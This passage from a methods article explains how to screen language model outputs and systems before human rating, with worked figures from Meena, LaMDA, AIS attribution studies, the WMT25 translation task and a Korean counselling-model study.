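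| Outputs that pass all three criteria | 0–1 | 1 | 23–26 |
| Outputs that pass at least two | 20–21 | 30 | 27–30 |
| Total passes, out of 90 | 51 | 61 | 83 |

Some entries are ranges because the researchers published only a total for each criterion, not the results for each output. For example, we can't tell how many of DeepSeek's unclear outputs were also incomplete. Qwen's figures are exact because all thirty of its outputs were complete and clear, so the only one that passed on format passed all three criteria. DeepSeek does much better if an output must pass all three, but Qwen does at least as well if two are enough.

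Multiplying the separate pass rates to fill such gaps can give a badly wrong result. In Vasileva's tests with eight instructions at once, models followed each instruction about 41% of the time. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but the models followed all eight instructions in 5.7% of cases. The 41% is an average over models of very different ability, and the strongest presumably account for most of the complete successes. The raters already have the information for a proper count, so the researcher only needs to add a column to the table.

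Requiring every pass also removes good outputs, because raters make mistakes. Suppose an output meets all three criteria, and the rater judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with no connection between the mistakes. The output survives with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857.

The screening would remove about four of thirty good outputs. With ten yes-or-no questions, one for each of the ten aspects, a good output's probability of passing would fall to 0.60, and the screening would remove twelve of the thirty.

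A more lenient rule keeps more good outputs but also lets through more bad ones. The table shows the chance of passing for a good output and for one that actually fails one criterion, assuming raters are right 95% of the time in both cases.

| Rule | Good output | Output with one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all three | 85.7% | 4.5% |
| Pass any two | 99.3% | 90.7% |
| Pass all three, with a second rater rechecking every "no" | 99.3% | 9.7% |

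Rechecking works much better than accepting two passes out of three. It keeps as many good outputs and lets through fewer than one in ten of the faulty ones. It adds little work if most answers are "yes", since the second rater looks only at the others. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because an output that misleads one rater is likely to mislead another.

Another drawback of totals is that a model can make up for a serious fault with strengths elsewhere. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a test of chatbots for people who care for relatives, avoided this. A model passed if it scored at least 70% and had no automatic fails, such as giving medical advice or missing a sign that the user was in crisis. Scores from 50% to 70% went to a manual check. The best of the four models averaged 75.9%, above the pass mark, but none detected even half of the crises. Madad works for a company that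 makes such tools and used models to judge the replies, but the rule would work just as well with human raters. For comments on game ideas, an unreadable reply could be an automatic fail, while one missing aspect out of ten could lower the total.

Ranking always produces a winner, even if every model is poor, so a researcher who ranks models should also set a minimum pass rate. If one model passes on 28 of 30 outputs and another on 27, a single doubtful judgement may have decided the order. The researcher should keep both models when the difference is that small.

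### Faults that a script can repair

Some faults can be fixed with a line of code, while others mean the model produced nothing useful. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a project on turning doctors' notes into billing codes, the researchers needed JSON with nothing around it. DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added a code fence, the markers that set off code from ordinary text, while a Mistral model never did. The researchers reworded their prompts and dropped the models that still did not comply. They could have kept any model whose only fault was the fence and used a script to remove it.

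A fence is often not the only fault in a reply. Verma removed the fences from 681 replies that had failed because of them, and only 48% then passed. Most of the others had text fields that were too long, which the original error message had not mentioned. In a small follow-up, Verma tried prompts that discouraged fences, and length failures seemed to become more common, probably because the fences had hidden them before. Raters who stop at the first fault will also miss any others, so they should answer every question about every output, and the researcher should screen repaired outputs again.

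The right fix for a truncated reply depends on the cause. If the limit was too low for a normal reply, the researcher can raise it and run the prompt again. If the model was looping, a higher limit will only produce more repetition, so it is better to cut the reply where the repetition starts. Vasileva scored whatever came before the cut, so instructions the model had already followed still counted. Without such a policy, one fault can count twice. Some of Llama's ten incomplete replies in the game-idea study may have lacked an aspect only because a loop used up the remaining space.

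No script can add a missing comment on art direction or resolve a contradiction, so faults like these should count in full. Raters should see other faults repaired only if the finished tool will repair them for users, for example by removing fences or cutting off loops. Either way, the researcher should apply the same repairs to every model and report the pass rates before and after them. For Qwen, the game-idea study gives only the pass rate before any repair, 1 out of 30.

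## Screening single outputs before rating them

Raters often screen single outputs through a chain of questions, moving on to a harder question only if the output passes an easier one. The best-known designs come from Google researchers, who used them on chatbots in 2020 and on text based on source documents in 2021. Later researchers have kept the method, though the models in those studies are long out of date. The studies' figures also show how easily the method's scores can mislead.

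### Making sense, then being specific

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented a chatbot called Meena and a two-question method for judging it. Crowd workers read a short conversation and a reply, and decided whether the reply made sense. They were told to reject anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they decided whether it was specific to the conversation. As a reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific.

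The researchers counted replies that made no sense as not specific, without asking. They then averaged the two rates to get a single score, SSA (sensibleness and specificity average):

SSA = (share of replies that make sense + share that are specific) / 2

Since a reply can be specific only if it makes sense, averaging the percentages of sensible and specific replies is the same as giving no points to a reply that makes no sense, half a point to one that makes sense but is generic, and a full point to one that is specific. In free conversation, the full version of Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. People's replies made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, so a perfect imitation of a person would score well below 100%.

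In each test on a fixed set of conversations, five workers labelled each of 1,477 replies. On average, they agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense (alpha 0.42) and 66% of the time on whether it was specific (alpha 0.30). Adiwardana and colleagues had asked about sense first because they considered it more concrete, and the higher agreement supports that view. But in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), which used the same two questions, alpha was lower for sense (0.41) than for specificity (0.45), even though workers agreed more often about sense (85.2% against 66.5%). Most of the replies probably made sense, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance.

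Skipping the second question also complicates the measurement of agreement. Suppose one rater thinks a reply makes no sense, and another finds it both sensible and specific. Under the Meena rule, the first rater's specificity label is automatically "no", so the two appear to disagree about specificity although only one of them considered it. It is better to calculate agreement on the second question only from outputs that both raters judged acceptable on the first, and to report how many there were.

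### Why an undemanding screen favours bland text

Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot to show that making sense isn't enough. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers judged that 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot with 762 million parameters. A researcher who kept the model with the higher pass rate would therefore have kept GenericBot.

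The order reversed on specificity. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, and their SSA scores were 35% and 51%, respectively. A score of 35% is generous for a bot with two replies, because the average gives half a point for any reply that is sensible but not specific. A researcher who wants informative replies should look at the specificity rate by itself.

GenericBot did well on the first question because that question only penalizes faults, and each claim is another chance for a fault. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being sound, a reply with one claim passes 95% of the time and a reply with eight claims passes 66% of the time. The longer reply may be far more useful, but the screen gives no credit for its seven extra claims.

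The same incentive can affect real systems. Adiwardana and colleagues had the impression that DialoGPT tended to give brief, generic replies, and suggested that its developers had optimized it for a kind of test in which chatty replies are more likely to contain mistakes. The developers had not released their code for choosing DialoGPT's words, so Adiwardana and colleagues had to write their own, which may be partly responsible for the replies they saw.

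Comments on game ideas can have the same problem. A reply with "This aspect could be developed further" under each of ten headings would pass on format and clarity, and also on completeness if the rubric asks only whether the reply mentions every aspect. To test for this, researchers can write an empty reply like this one and have raters screen it, unlabelled, among the real outputs. If it passes, the researchers can make the completeness question stricter, or at least avoid ranking models by pass rate and leave specificity to the detailed rubric.

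### Longer chains and separate questions

Meena's successor at Google was LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) argued that sense and specificity no longer captured quality as chatbots improved. Their example was a reply to "How do I throw a ball?" that tells the user to pick the ball up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but useless. They therefore added a third question, whether the reply was interesting, which covered wit, insight and the likelihood of arousing curiosity.

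Workers could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". A "no" or "maybe" ended the questions for that reply and counted as "no" on the remaining questions. Five workers labelled each reply, and at least three had to say "yes" for it to pass. LaMDA's replies made sense 92.3% of the time.

A chain like this makes the last score hard to interpret. If three of five workers find an odd joke funny and the other two find it senseless, it can still count as interesting, but if one of the three doubts whether it makes sense, it counts as neither sensible nor interesting. A low rate for interestingness can therefore come from dull, generic or confused replies. Reporting how many replies reached each question lets readers distinguish these causes.

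By 2024, researchers often learned little from asking raters whether an output made sense. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) had raters score sensibleness and interestingness separately. Three of the chatbots had average sensibleness scores of 0.842, 0.846 and 0.853, each with a margin of 0.013, so their order could easily be due to chance. Their interestingness scores were lower and slightly further apart, ranging from 0.697 to 0.738.

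Evaluators can also drop the chain and ask each question separately. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users marked which of a chatbot's responses did not make sense and, separately, which were not specific to what they had said. They found OpenAI's TextDavinci the most sensible of the models and an older one, Davinci, the most specific, and were about equally inclined to keep talking to either. Asking separately makes this trade-off visible, but it also allows a reply to count as specific even if it makes no sense.

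### Why the raters don't see the source at first

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* applied the two-step method to text that is supposed to come from a source document. Under its framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), an output meets the standard if a reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, ..." with the output filling the gap. That test works only if the output has a clear meaning, so raters first judge whether it is interpretable.

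For example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. The reply "He was 25 years old" is interpretable because the conversation makes clear who "he" is, but "The band was The Beatles" is not, because nobody has mentioned a band. At this point, raters see the earlier conversation but not the source. When they later judge whether the source supports the reply, they answer "no" if even one detail is unsupported.

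The researchers hid the source because people read cooperatively and fill in gaps. Suppose a summary says that "she" won an award in 2009 but never names her. A rater with the article open can find the name there and may not notice that the summary left it out. The researchers found that hiding the source was crucial for making raters strict about interpretability. Raters also need to judge the output before they see the source, because afterward they can't judge it without that knowledge.

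The context to hide from raters depends on what the eventual reader will have. The reader of a news summary may never open the article, so a rater should be able to understand the summary without it. A game designer who gets comments on an idea already knows the idea, so raters can fairly read it first. Without it, they would reject some comments as unclear that the designer would understand.

Raters could flag an item as impossible to judge instead of answering, for instance if the output was empty, the text contained garbled characters, or the source was too short or too technical to understand. The researchers left flagged items out of both scores and reported their share separately. Including them would have counted faults in the display or the source against the model.

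Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad judged the outputs, with five rating each one. They had no background in linguistics and learned the task in stages. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, they wrote a justification for every rating. The researchers looked for common errors, rewrote the instructions to address them, and later settled difficult cases that the raters had collected. The time needed for an item from a conversation fell from 375 seconds in the pilot to 137 at the start of the main study and 73 by the end. The first drop was partly because raters no longer wrote justifications. News summaries still took 264 seconds at the end, so a researcher planning a budget should time trained raters on the actual material.

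### Agreement with each other and with experts

The researchers tested the method on four datasets. The table gives the share of pairs of ratings that matched, followed by alpha.

| Dataset | Interpretable | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| QReCC (answers to questions in conversation) | 96%, 0.91 | 89%, 0.76 |
| ToTTo (sentences describing a table) | 95%, 0.84 | 92%, 0.74 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (informative chat) | 93%, 0.60 | 88%, 0.79 |
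| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 80%, 0.46 | 89%, 0.69 |

Interpretability was the more reliable question by alpha in two datasets, and support was in the other two. In Wizard of Wikipedia, alpha for interpretability was low even though raters seldom disagreed. This is because at least 98% of the texts passed, excluding one old model's outputs. Raters did disagree more about the news summaries, matching on only 80% of pairs.

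Another problem is that the outputs whose meaning is most doubtful get the fewest judgements in the second phase. If only three of the five raters find an output interpretable, only those three answer the question about support.

Two of the researchers also rated 50 news summaries and 50 QReCC answers, then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. The raters matched this consensus on the interpretability of the summaries 60% of the time, and alpha was within 0.04 of zero, about what chance would produce. They matched it 86% of the time on whether the source supported the summary, with an alpha of 0.61. Alpha was 0.54 on both questions for the QReCC answers.

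The experts were usually stricter than the raters. For example, the raters passed a summary that said a television presenter had left out the letter "c" when he wrote "the word" on a whiteboard, but didn't say which word. The researchers accepted this leniency because interpretability was only a preliminary filter, and the raters mostly agreed with the experts about support. That is reasonable if support is the main result, but it makes the pass rates for interpretability on news summaries poor evidence of how clear the summaries were. The raters' agreement with each other, an alpha of 0.46, did not show that they were using a different standard from the experts.

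### Conditional and joint scores

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* gives the second result as a share of the interpretable outputs, not of all outputs. This is a conditional score. The joint score is the share of all outputs that pass both questions:

joint score = pass rate on the first question × conditional score on the second

Unlike multiplying separate pass rates, this is exact, because the conditional score already leaves out everything that failed the first question.

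The difference is large for T5, a Google language model, on 200 QReCC questions. One version had only general training, and another had further training (fine-tuning) on QReCC conversations. Both came in a small size and a larger "base" size.

| Model | Interpretable | Supported, of those | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, general training only | 43.0% | 82.6% | 35.5% |
| Base, general training only | 47.0% | 69.1% | 32.5% |
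| Small, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% |
| Base, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

The joint score in the last column is the product of the other two scores. For the small model with general training, 86 of 200 answers were interpretable, and the source supported 71 of those. One uninterpretable answer was "ginger", in reply to a question about how the members of a band had met. For the small fine-tuned model, the figures were 198 and 174. A user would therefore get a clear, supported answer about a third of the time from the first model and almost nine times in ten from the second. The conditional scores are much closer, at 82.6% and 87.9%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant at the 1% level that the researchers used.

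Conditional scores can also exaggerate a difference. The two models with only general training differ by 13.5 points in the conditional score and 3 points in the joint score. The larger model gave more interpretable answers, but the source supported a smaller share of them.

The conditional scores of two models also cover different questions. The small general model's 82.6% comes from the 86 questions to which it gave an interpretable answer, and these may have been easier than average. Raters never saw the sources for the other 114, so we don't know whether the same share of those answers would have been supported. A researcher could estimate this by having raters answer the second rating question for a sample of them anyway.

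The joint score is better for choosing a model whose outputs go straight to users. The conditional score helps identify what needs repair, and may matter more if the finished tool can detect unclear outputs and try again. A report of either score needs to include the pass rate on the first question.

The specificity rate in the Meena study is a joint score, because every reply that made no sense counted as not specific. It isn't comparable with a conditional score from another study until it is divided by the share of replies that made sense. Of two older chatbots in the study, Mitsuku made sense 72% of the time and was specific 40% of the time, while Cleverbot's rates were 68% and 45%. Averaging the two rates gives both chatbots an SSA of 56%, but among replies that made sense, 56% of Mitsuku's and 66% of Cleverbot's were specific.

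Thoppilan and colleagues scored LaMDA's factual claims in both ways. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the share whose claims a known source supports. Informativeness is the number of those supported replies divided by all replies. A remark such as "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it leaves groundedness unchanged but lowers informativeness. A chatbot could beat LaMDA's groundedness of 73.2% by making only a few safe claims. GenericBot would have an informativeness of zero.

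Excluding flagged outputs also changes the denominator of a model's score. On ToTTo, raters flagged 6% of outputs from the largest T5 model and none from the largest ByT5, a related model. On the unflagged outputs, T5's joint score is 76.1% and ByT5's is 68.5%. But the raters said they flagged T5's outputs for faults such as unreadable characters, which a user would also see. If those outputs count as failures, T5's score falls to about 71.5%, and its lead shrinks from nearly 8 points to 3. Raters should therefore flag only faults in the display or the source, and faults in the output should count against the model.

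Even a high joint score doesn't establish that a text is good, because a program can easily pass the second question by copying its source, much as GenericBot could safely answer "I don't know." A program that copied sentences from news articles had a joint score of 89.5%. The reference summaries, taken from highlights that journalists had written, scored only 46.5%, partly because they mentioned facts from outside the article. Raters were instructed to ignore relevance and other qualities, so a well-supported but irrelevant sentence could pass.

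### When the prompt is at fault

Screening can reject an output for reasons unrelated to the model. In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, crowd workers checked each pair of question and answer against four conditions. The question had to be understandable, contain no more than one sub-question, and not rest on an assumption that the answer rejected. The fourth condition, the only one purely about the answer, was that the answer had to address the question properly.

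Among question-answer pairs with answers written by Reddit users, 19% failed the screening. In 10% of the pairs, the answer rejected an assumption in the question, which a good answer often should do. Another 10% had no valid answer, and some pairs had more than one fault. These exclusions made sense for a study of how answers are organized, but in a comparison of models they could penalize the model that corrects a user's mistake. It is better to screen the prompts before collecting any outputs, and then ask only about the outputs.

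The check also covered 193 answers from a 2021 model. The workers rejected 78 of them (40%), and for 60 of those, at least two workers ticked "no valid answer". The automatic metric ROUGE did not reveal the problem, because the model's answers scored higher on average than human answers to the same questions (23.19 against 21.28).

The workers found the model's answers harder to judge, too. Kappa was 0.51 for human answers and 0.26 for the model's. The researchers therefore required all three workers to accept a pair, and if only two did, a fourth decided. After the extra votes, kappa rose to 0.70 for human answers and 0.61 for the model's. The rule saves time by adding votes only for split decisions, but the earlier figures better reflect how hard the judgement was. With a kappa of 0.26, a different group of workers might well have rejected different answers.

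Linguistics students labelled what each sentence in the accepted answers did, such as giving an example or summarizing the answer. Even after screening, they agreed less on the model's answers (kappa of 0.31) than on human ones (about 0.45). The researchers had originally planned to use crowd workers for this phase as well, but the workers struggled with it in a pilot.

### Revealing information without skipping questions

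A study can hide information in the first phase and still keep the outputs that fail. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) used a language model to turn Korean exam questions into harder ones that required the same knowledge. Its raters screened these new questions rather than models' answers, but the procedure would work for either.

For each question, the raters first saw the text, the answer options and the correct answer. They judged whether the question read naturally, described a realistic situation, and avoided giving away the answer through length, grammar or format. They were told not to check the facts yet. After recording these judgements, they saw the "anchor bundle", a list of the facts and rules that the question was allowed to depend on. They then judged whether these were enough to reach the answer, and whether the question required the intended kind of reasoning.

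Every question went through both stages, even if it failed a criterion in the first. Of 301 questions, 252 passed all five criteria. The other 49 had about 65 failures, about 46 of them on the three criteria that raters judged without the bundle. All 301 had already passed an automatic check by a language model on eleven criteria.

Stopping at the first failure would have saved the raters little work here, since they would have skipped the bundle for at most 49 of the 301 questions. The researchers would also have lost information they needed, because they sent the raters' reasons back to the language model for a revision, which fixed 35 of the 49. When most outputs pass and someone intends to repair the rest, it makes sense to reveal the information in stages but ask raters every question.

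Kim and colleagues could also have hidden the correct answer from their raters at first. The raters knew the answer when they judged whether its wording gave it away, and a clue can look obvious or go unnoticed once a rater knows the answer. Having them guess from the options first would have directly tested whether the wording gave the answer away, and would have taken a few more seconds per question.

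## Screening whole models with automatic scores

An automatic metric or a model judge can also screen the models, so that people rate only those that remain. This screening takes none of the raters' time, so each model it removes reduces their total work.

Automatic scores also make the first phase harder to interpret. A human rater answers a written question, such as whether a reply covers all ten aspects. Most metrics give one number for overall quality, without showing which faults lowered it.

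WMT25, the 2025 edition of an annual machine-translation competition, used this design on a large scale. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems, 36 from competitors and 24 added by the organizers. A system is a model or an online translation service, plus any software its makers built around it. People rated translations in 16 of about 30 language pairs. For English to Egyptian Arabic, each system they rated took 398 ratings of about 40 seconds each, or 4.5 hours in total. The organizers left 19 of the 37 systems in that pair out of the human evaluation, which saved about 85 hours.

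### How WMT25 turned five scores into one

The organizers called their combined score AutoRank. For most language pairs, it used five scores for every translated paragraph:

- Two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, scored the translation without seeing a human one. Their prompt, GEMBA-ESA, named the target language.
- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, two models trained to predict people's ratings, compared the translation with a human reference.
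- CometKiwi-XL, also trained to predict people's ratings, used only the source text and the translation.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, set out how they combined these:

1. Average each metric's scores over all of a system's paragraphs.
2. Subtract the median system's average on that metric.
3. Divide by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile, the score that a quarter of the systems fall below.
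4. Average the five results, giving each the same weight.
5. Stretch the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems.

Steps 2 and 3 put the metrics on a common scale:

z = (system's score − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

Dividing by the full range, from best to worst, would let one terrible system squeeze all the others together near the top.

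In the preliminary figures for Egyptian Arabic, averaging put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a competitor's system with 7 billion parameters, above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both model judges scored Gemini higher, but all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. With GPT-4.1 as judge, Gemini scored 84.5, the best of the 37 systems. The median was 64.1 and the 25th percentile 56.1, so Gemini's z was (84.5 − 64.1) / (84.5 − 56.1) = 0.72. Shy-hunyuan-MT's was 0.38. On CometKiwi-XL, Gemini was the median system, with a z of 0, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's z was 0.80. With all five scores weighted equally, the averages were 0.62 for Shy-hunyuan-MT and 0.32 for Gemini, which gave them AutoRanks of 1.0 and 5.6.

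### Places reserved for small systems

Typically, 18 systems in each language pair went on to human rating. The organizers first took the eight best "constrained" systems, which had at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights. They then filled the remaining places with the best of the other systems. Any system left out kept its automatic rank as its official result.

In Egyptian Arabic, the fifteen systems with the best AutoRanks all qualified for human evaluation. Cohere's Command A was the last of them, with an AutoRank of 8.3 (lower is better). AyaExpanse-32B came next with 8.4 but did not qualify, because its 32 billion parameters made it too large for the places reserved for smaller models. CommandR7B, with 7 billion parameters, got one of those places with an AutoRank of 11.3. Five other systems with better AutoRanks than CommandR7B also did not qualify.

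The quota sensibly encourages work that other researchers can reproduce, but it also means that systems were chosen for human rating partly because they were small and open. The final table lists every unrated system below all the rated ones. AyaExpanse-32B, whose translations nobody rated, therefore officially ranks below a system that raters scored 0.9 out of 100.

In Egyptian Arabic, three systems reached human raters only because of the quota of reserved places. Raters gave two of them, CommandR7B and AyaExpanse-8B, less than 4 out of 100. The third, IRB-MT, ranked 22nd of 37 by AutoRank but sixth of the 18 systems that people rated. Some of the systems that the screen excluded may have been as good as IRB-MT.

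### How the automatic leaders fared with raters

For the Egyptian Arabic pair, as for most others, the raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the whole paragraph from 0 to 100. The table shows their average scores and the preliminary automatic results for ten of the systems.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | AutoRank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
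| Wenyiil | 0.650 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 0.645 | 73.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 0.644 | 69.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 84.5 | 5.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 6.5 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 80.0 | 8.3 | 74.0 |
| AyaExpanse-32B | 0.585 | 68.8 | 8.4 | not rated |
| IRB-MT | 0.532 | 67.5 | 10.8 | 51.9 |
| CommandR7B | 0.588 | 59.0 | 11.3 | 3.7 |

Raters gave the four systems with the best automatic scores less than 4 each. Command A, which had barely qualified for human evaluation, came second among the systems in the human ratings. CometKiwi-XL ranked the systems worse than chance. Of the 18 rated systems, the six with the lowest CometKiwi-XL scores were the only six that raters scored above 50.

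The likely reason is that many systems tended, as Kocmi and colleagues noticed, to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. CometKiwi-XL receives no information about which variety the user wanted, so fluent Standard Arabic can score well. The organizers did not publish how many such translations each system produced, but it is hard to see what else would bring several otherwise capable systems close to zero. The three raters evidently treated the fault alike, since their scores on a shared set of texts correlated at 0.96. Many Egyptians can read Standard Arabic, so a score of 3 means that the system didn't do what the task asked, even if the raters could understand the text.

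One of the five automatic scores, from GPT-4.1 as a judge, put the same five systems at the top as people did. But GPT-4.1 was itself one of those five systems, and Command A did less well as a judge, so nobody could have known beforehand which score to trust.

The screen could detect some language faults. The organizers tested how CometKiwi-XL scores output that copies the source text instead of translating it. Human translations averaged 0.55 and untranslated text 0.23, with half-copied paragraphs in between. A screen like this would reject a system that failed to translate at all.

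An automatic screen can be inaccurate and still work if it lets many systems through. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in every language pair but one. With human raters, first place was within its range of possible ranks in three of the 16 pairs (Czech to Ukrainian, English to Italian and English to Korean). It came second in Russian and Czech and about eighth in Japanese. The raters put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. Its AutoRank was never worse than 6.1, so it always got one of the 18 places in the human evaluation. If the organizers had sent only the automatic winner forward, they would have missed Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly every pair.

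### Systems tuned to the screen

Shy-hunyuan-MT's makers had trained it on scores from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the screen, and from the GEMBA judge running on a different model, DeepSeek V3. In such training, the model writes translations, the metric scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring translations. Kocmi and colleagues thought this might explain why the system did so much better on metrics than in human evaluation, and they saw similar drops for other systems whose makers had used metrics.

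Bhojpuri, the only language pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not lead, seems to support them. The organizers doubted that their usual metrics worked for Bhojpuri, so they used only chrF++, an older metric that, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35, and the raters, who saw it only because of the quota, gave it 1.7 out of 100. But it led in Maasai, where the organizers also used only chrF++, so tuning can't explain every one of its first places. All the Maasai scores are hard to interpret, since even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

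A system's makers can also tune it without further training, by having it write several translations of each text and submitting the one that a metric scores highest. Suppose it writes eight equally good translations, and the metric's error on each is random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 4.3 points with no improvement in quality. The system keeps all of this gain if the screen uses the same metric, because the errors repeat, but none of it if the screen's metric has unrelated errors. Eleven teams at WMT25 used a related method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate most like the others according to a metric. Nine reported using quality estimation, the family of metrics that includes CometKiwi-XL.

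None of this broke the rules, and tuning to a metric may well improve a system. Human raters still scored Shy-hunyuan-MT highest among constrained systems in ten language pairs. But once developers have tuned a system to a metric, that metric can't measure the improvement. Many papers report no other measurement. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, a paper on a tool for human rating, found that 55 of 82 recent papers on translation models reported no human evaluation.

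The problem gets worse as systems improve. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, compared the 2024 and 2026 WMT test sets using human ratings of one strong system. For widely used languages, errors on the 2024 set were so rare that differences in XCOMET scores depended more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on mistakes. Screening on such a test set would mostly separate systems by word choice.

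### A judge that missed a difference in safety

WMT25's five scores all measured general quality. A model judge can instead score several named criteria, which may keep an important one from being obscured by the total. Han, So and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling* to score replies to diary entries from a Korean mental-health app. They wanted a model small enough to run on a clinic's own computers, so that patients' entries would not have to leave the clinic.

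The researchers trained three small models on 1,558 diary entries with professionally reviewed replies. The models were SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 Light, LG's EXAONE 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the first phase, GPT-5 scored each model's replies under 40 combinations of five temperatures and eight values of top_p, which limits how many of the less probable words the model can choose from. For each model, the researchers kept the combination with the highest average score across individualization, supportiveness, cultural appropriateness and safety. The screen eliminated only settings, so all three models advanced to the second phase.

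In the second phase, ten psychiatrists rated the replies that the three models and GPT-4o wrote to 50 diary entries, using the same four criteria on a scale from 1 to 5. The replies came in random order, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. GPT-5 also scored the four models. Each cell below gives GPT-5's mean, then the psychiatrists'. The last row is the plain average of the four rows above it.

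| Criterion | GPT-4o | A.X 4.0 Light | EXAONE 3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualization | 2.96 / 3.44 | 2.70 / 3.31 | 2.26 / 3.06 | 2.24 / 3.03 |
| Supportiveness | 3.34 / 3.45 | 3.42 / 3.39 | 2.66 / 3.17 | 2.58 / 3.23 |
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.72 / 3.29 | 4.38 / 3.30 | 3.64 / 3.05 | 3.06 / 3.08 |
| Safety | 3.90 / 3.33 | 3.96 / 3.11 | 3.96 / 3.09 | 3.74 / 3.08 |
| Average | 3.48 / 3.38 | 3.62 / 3.28 | 3.13 / 3.09 | 2.91 / 3.11 |

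On safety, GPT-5 scored GPT-4o slightly below two of the small models. The psychiatrists rated GPT-4o safest, and its lead over each small model was statistically significant. GPT-5's gap of 0.06 is far too small to count as a real preference, because its scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 over 50 replies. GPT-5 therefore missed a difference that the psychiatrists found. This is still a serious problem for screening, since a researcher who kept only the model with the best average from GPT-5 would have chosen A.X 4.0 Light and dropped the model that the psychiatrists considered safest.

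That average depends heavily on cultural appropriateness, where GPT-5 scored A.X 4.0 Light 0.66 higher than GPT-4o. The psychiatrists scored it 0.01 higher, effectively a tie. Part of A.X 4.0 Light's lead in GPT-5's scores may come from tuning, because GPT-5 chose settings only for the small models, while GPT-4o ran on its defaults. The researchers published no scores for the small models before tuning in the main paper, so the size of this advantage is unknown. The psychiatrists' comparison isn't entirely free of it either, since they read replies written under the settings GPT-5 chose.

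This study's tables are more reliable than its text. Han and colleagues wrote that 86% of the psychiatrists' safety ratings for GPT-4o were 4 or 5. Even if those were all 4s and the rest were all 1s, the mean would be 0.86 × 4 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.58, but the table gives 3.33. They also wrote that GPT-5 gave the vast majority of replies a perfect safety score of 5, but the means and standard deviations they report imply that fewer than 60% of any model's replies got a 5. Finally, they wrote that GPT-5 ranked the models correctly, but its ranking of the four models fully matches the psychiatrists' only for individualization.

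The tables still support their practical advice, which was to use model judges for preliminary screening and for choosing settings, and human experts for the final decision, especially on safety. Although the prompt named safety, the judge's score did not necessarily measure what the psychiatrists meant by the word.

### Using unlike metrics without averaging them

Evaluators usually respond to such failures by combining several metrics, hoping that their errors differ. WMT25 did this, and its metrics often disagreed. Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to sort the translations of each paragraph into ten bands. For 24% of the roughly 370,000 translations, the highest and lowest bands that the metrics assigned were at least six apart. But Kocmi and colleagues had also warned in the preliminary ranking that the trained metrics' scores were often highly correlated, so giving three similar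 metrics equal weight may amount to counting one measurement three times.

Averaging also discards the disagreement between metrics, which is the most useful thing about having different ones. An alternative is to send a system forward if it does well on any of them. On the preliminary figures for Egyptian Arabic, keeping every system in the top five on at least one of the five scores would have kept 12 systems, including the five that raters scored highest. The top 12 by AutoRank leave out two of those five, Command A and Claude 4. This example relies on hindsight, and the rule also lets in every system tuned to any one of the metrics. However, raters will still evaluate those systems, while they will never see a good system that the screen drops.

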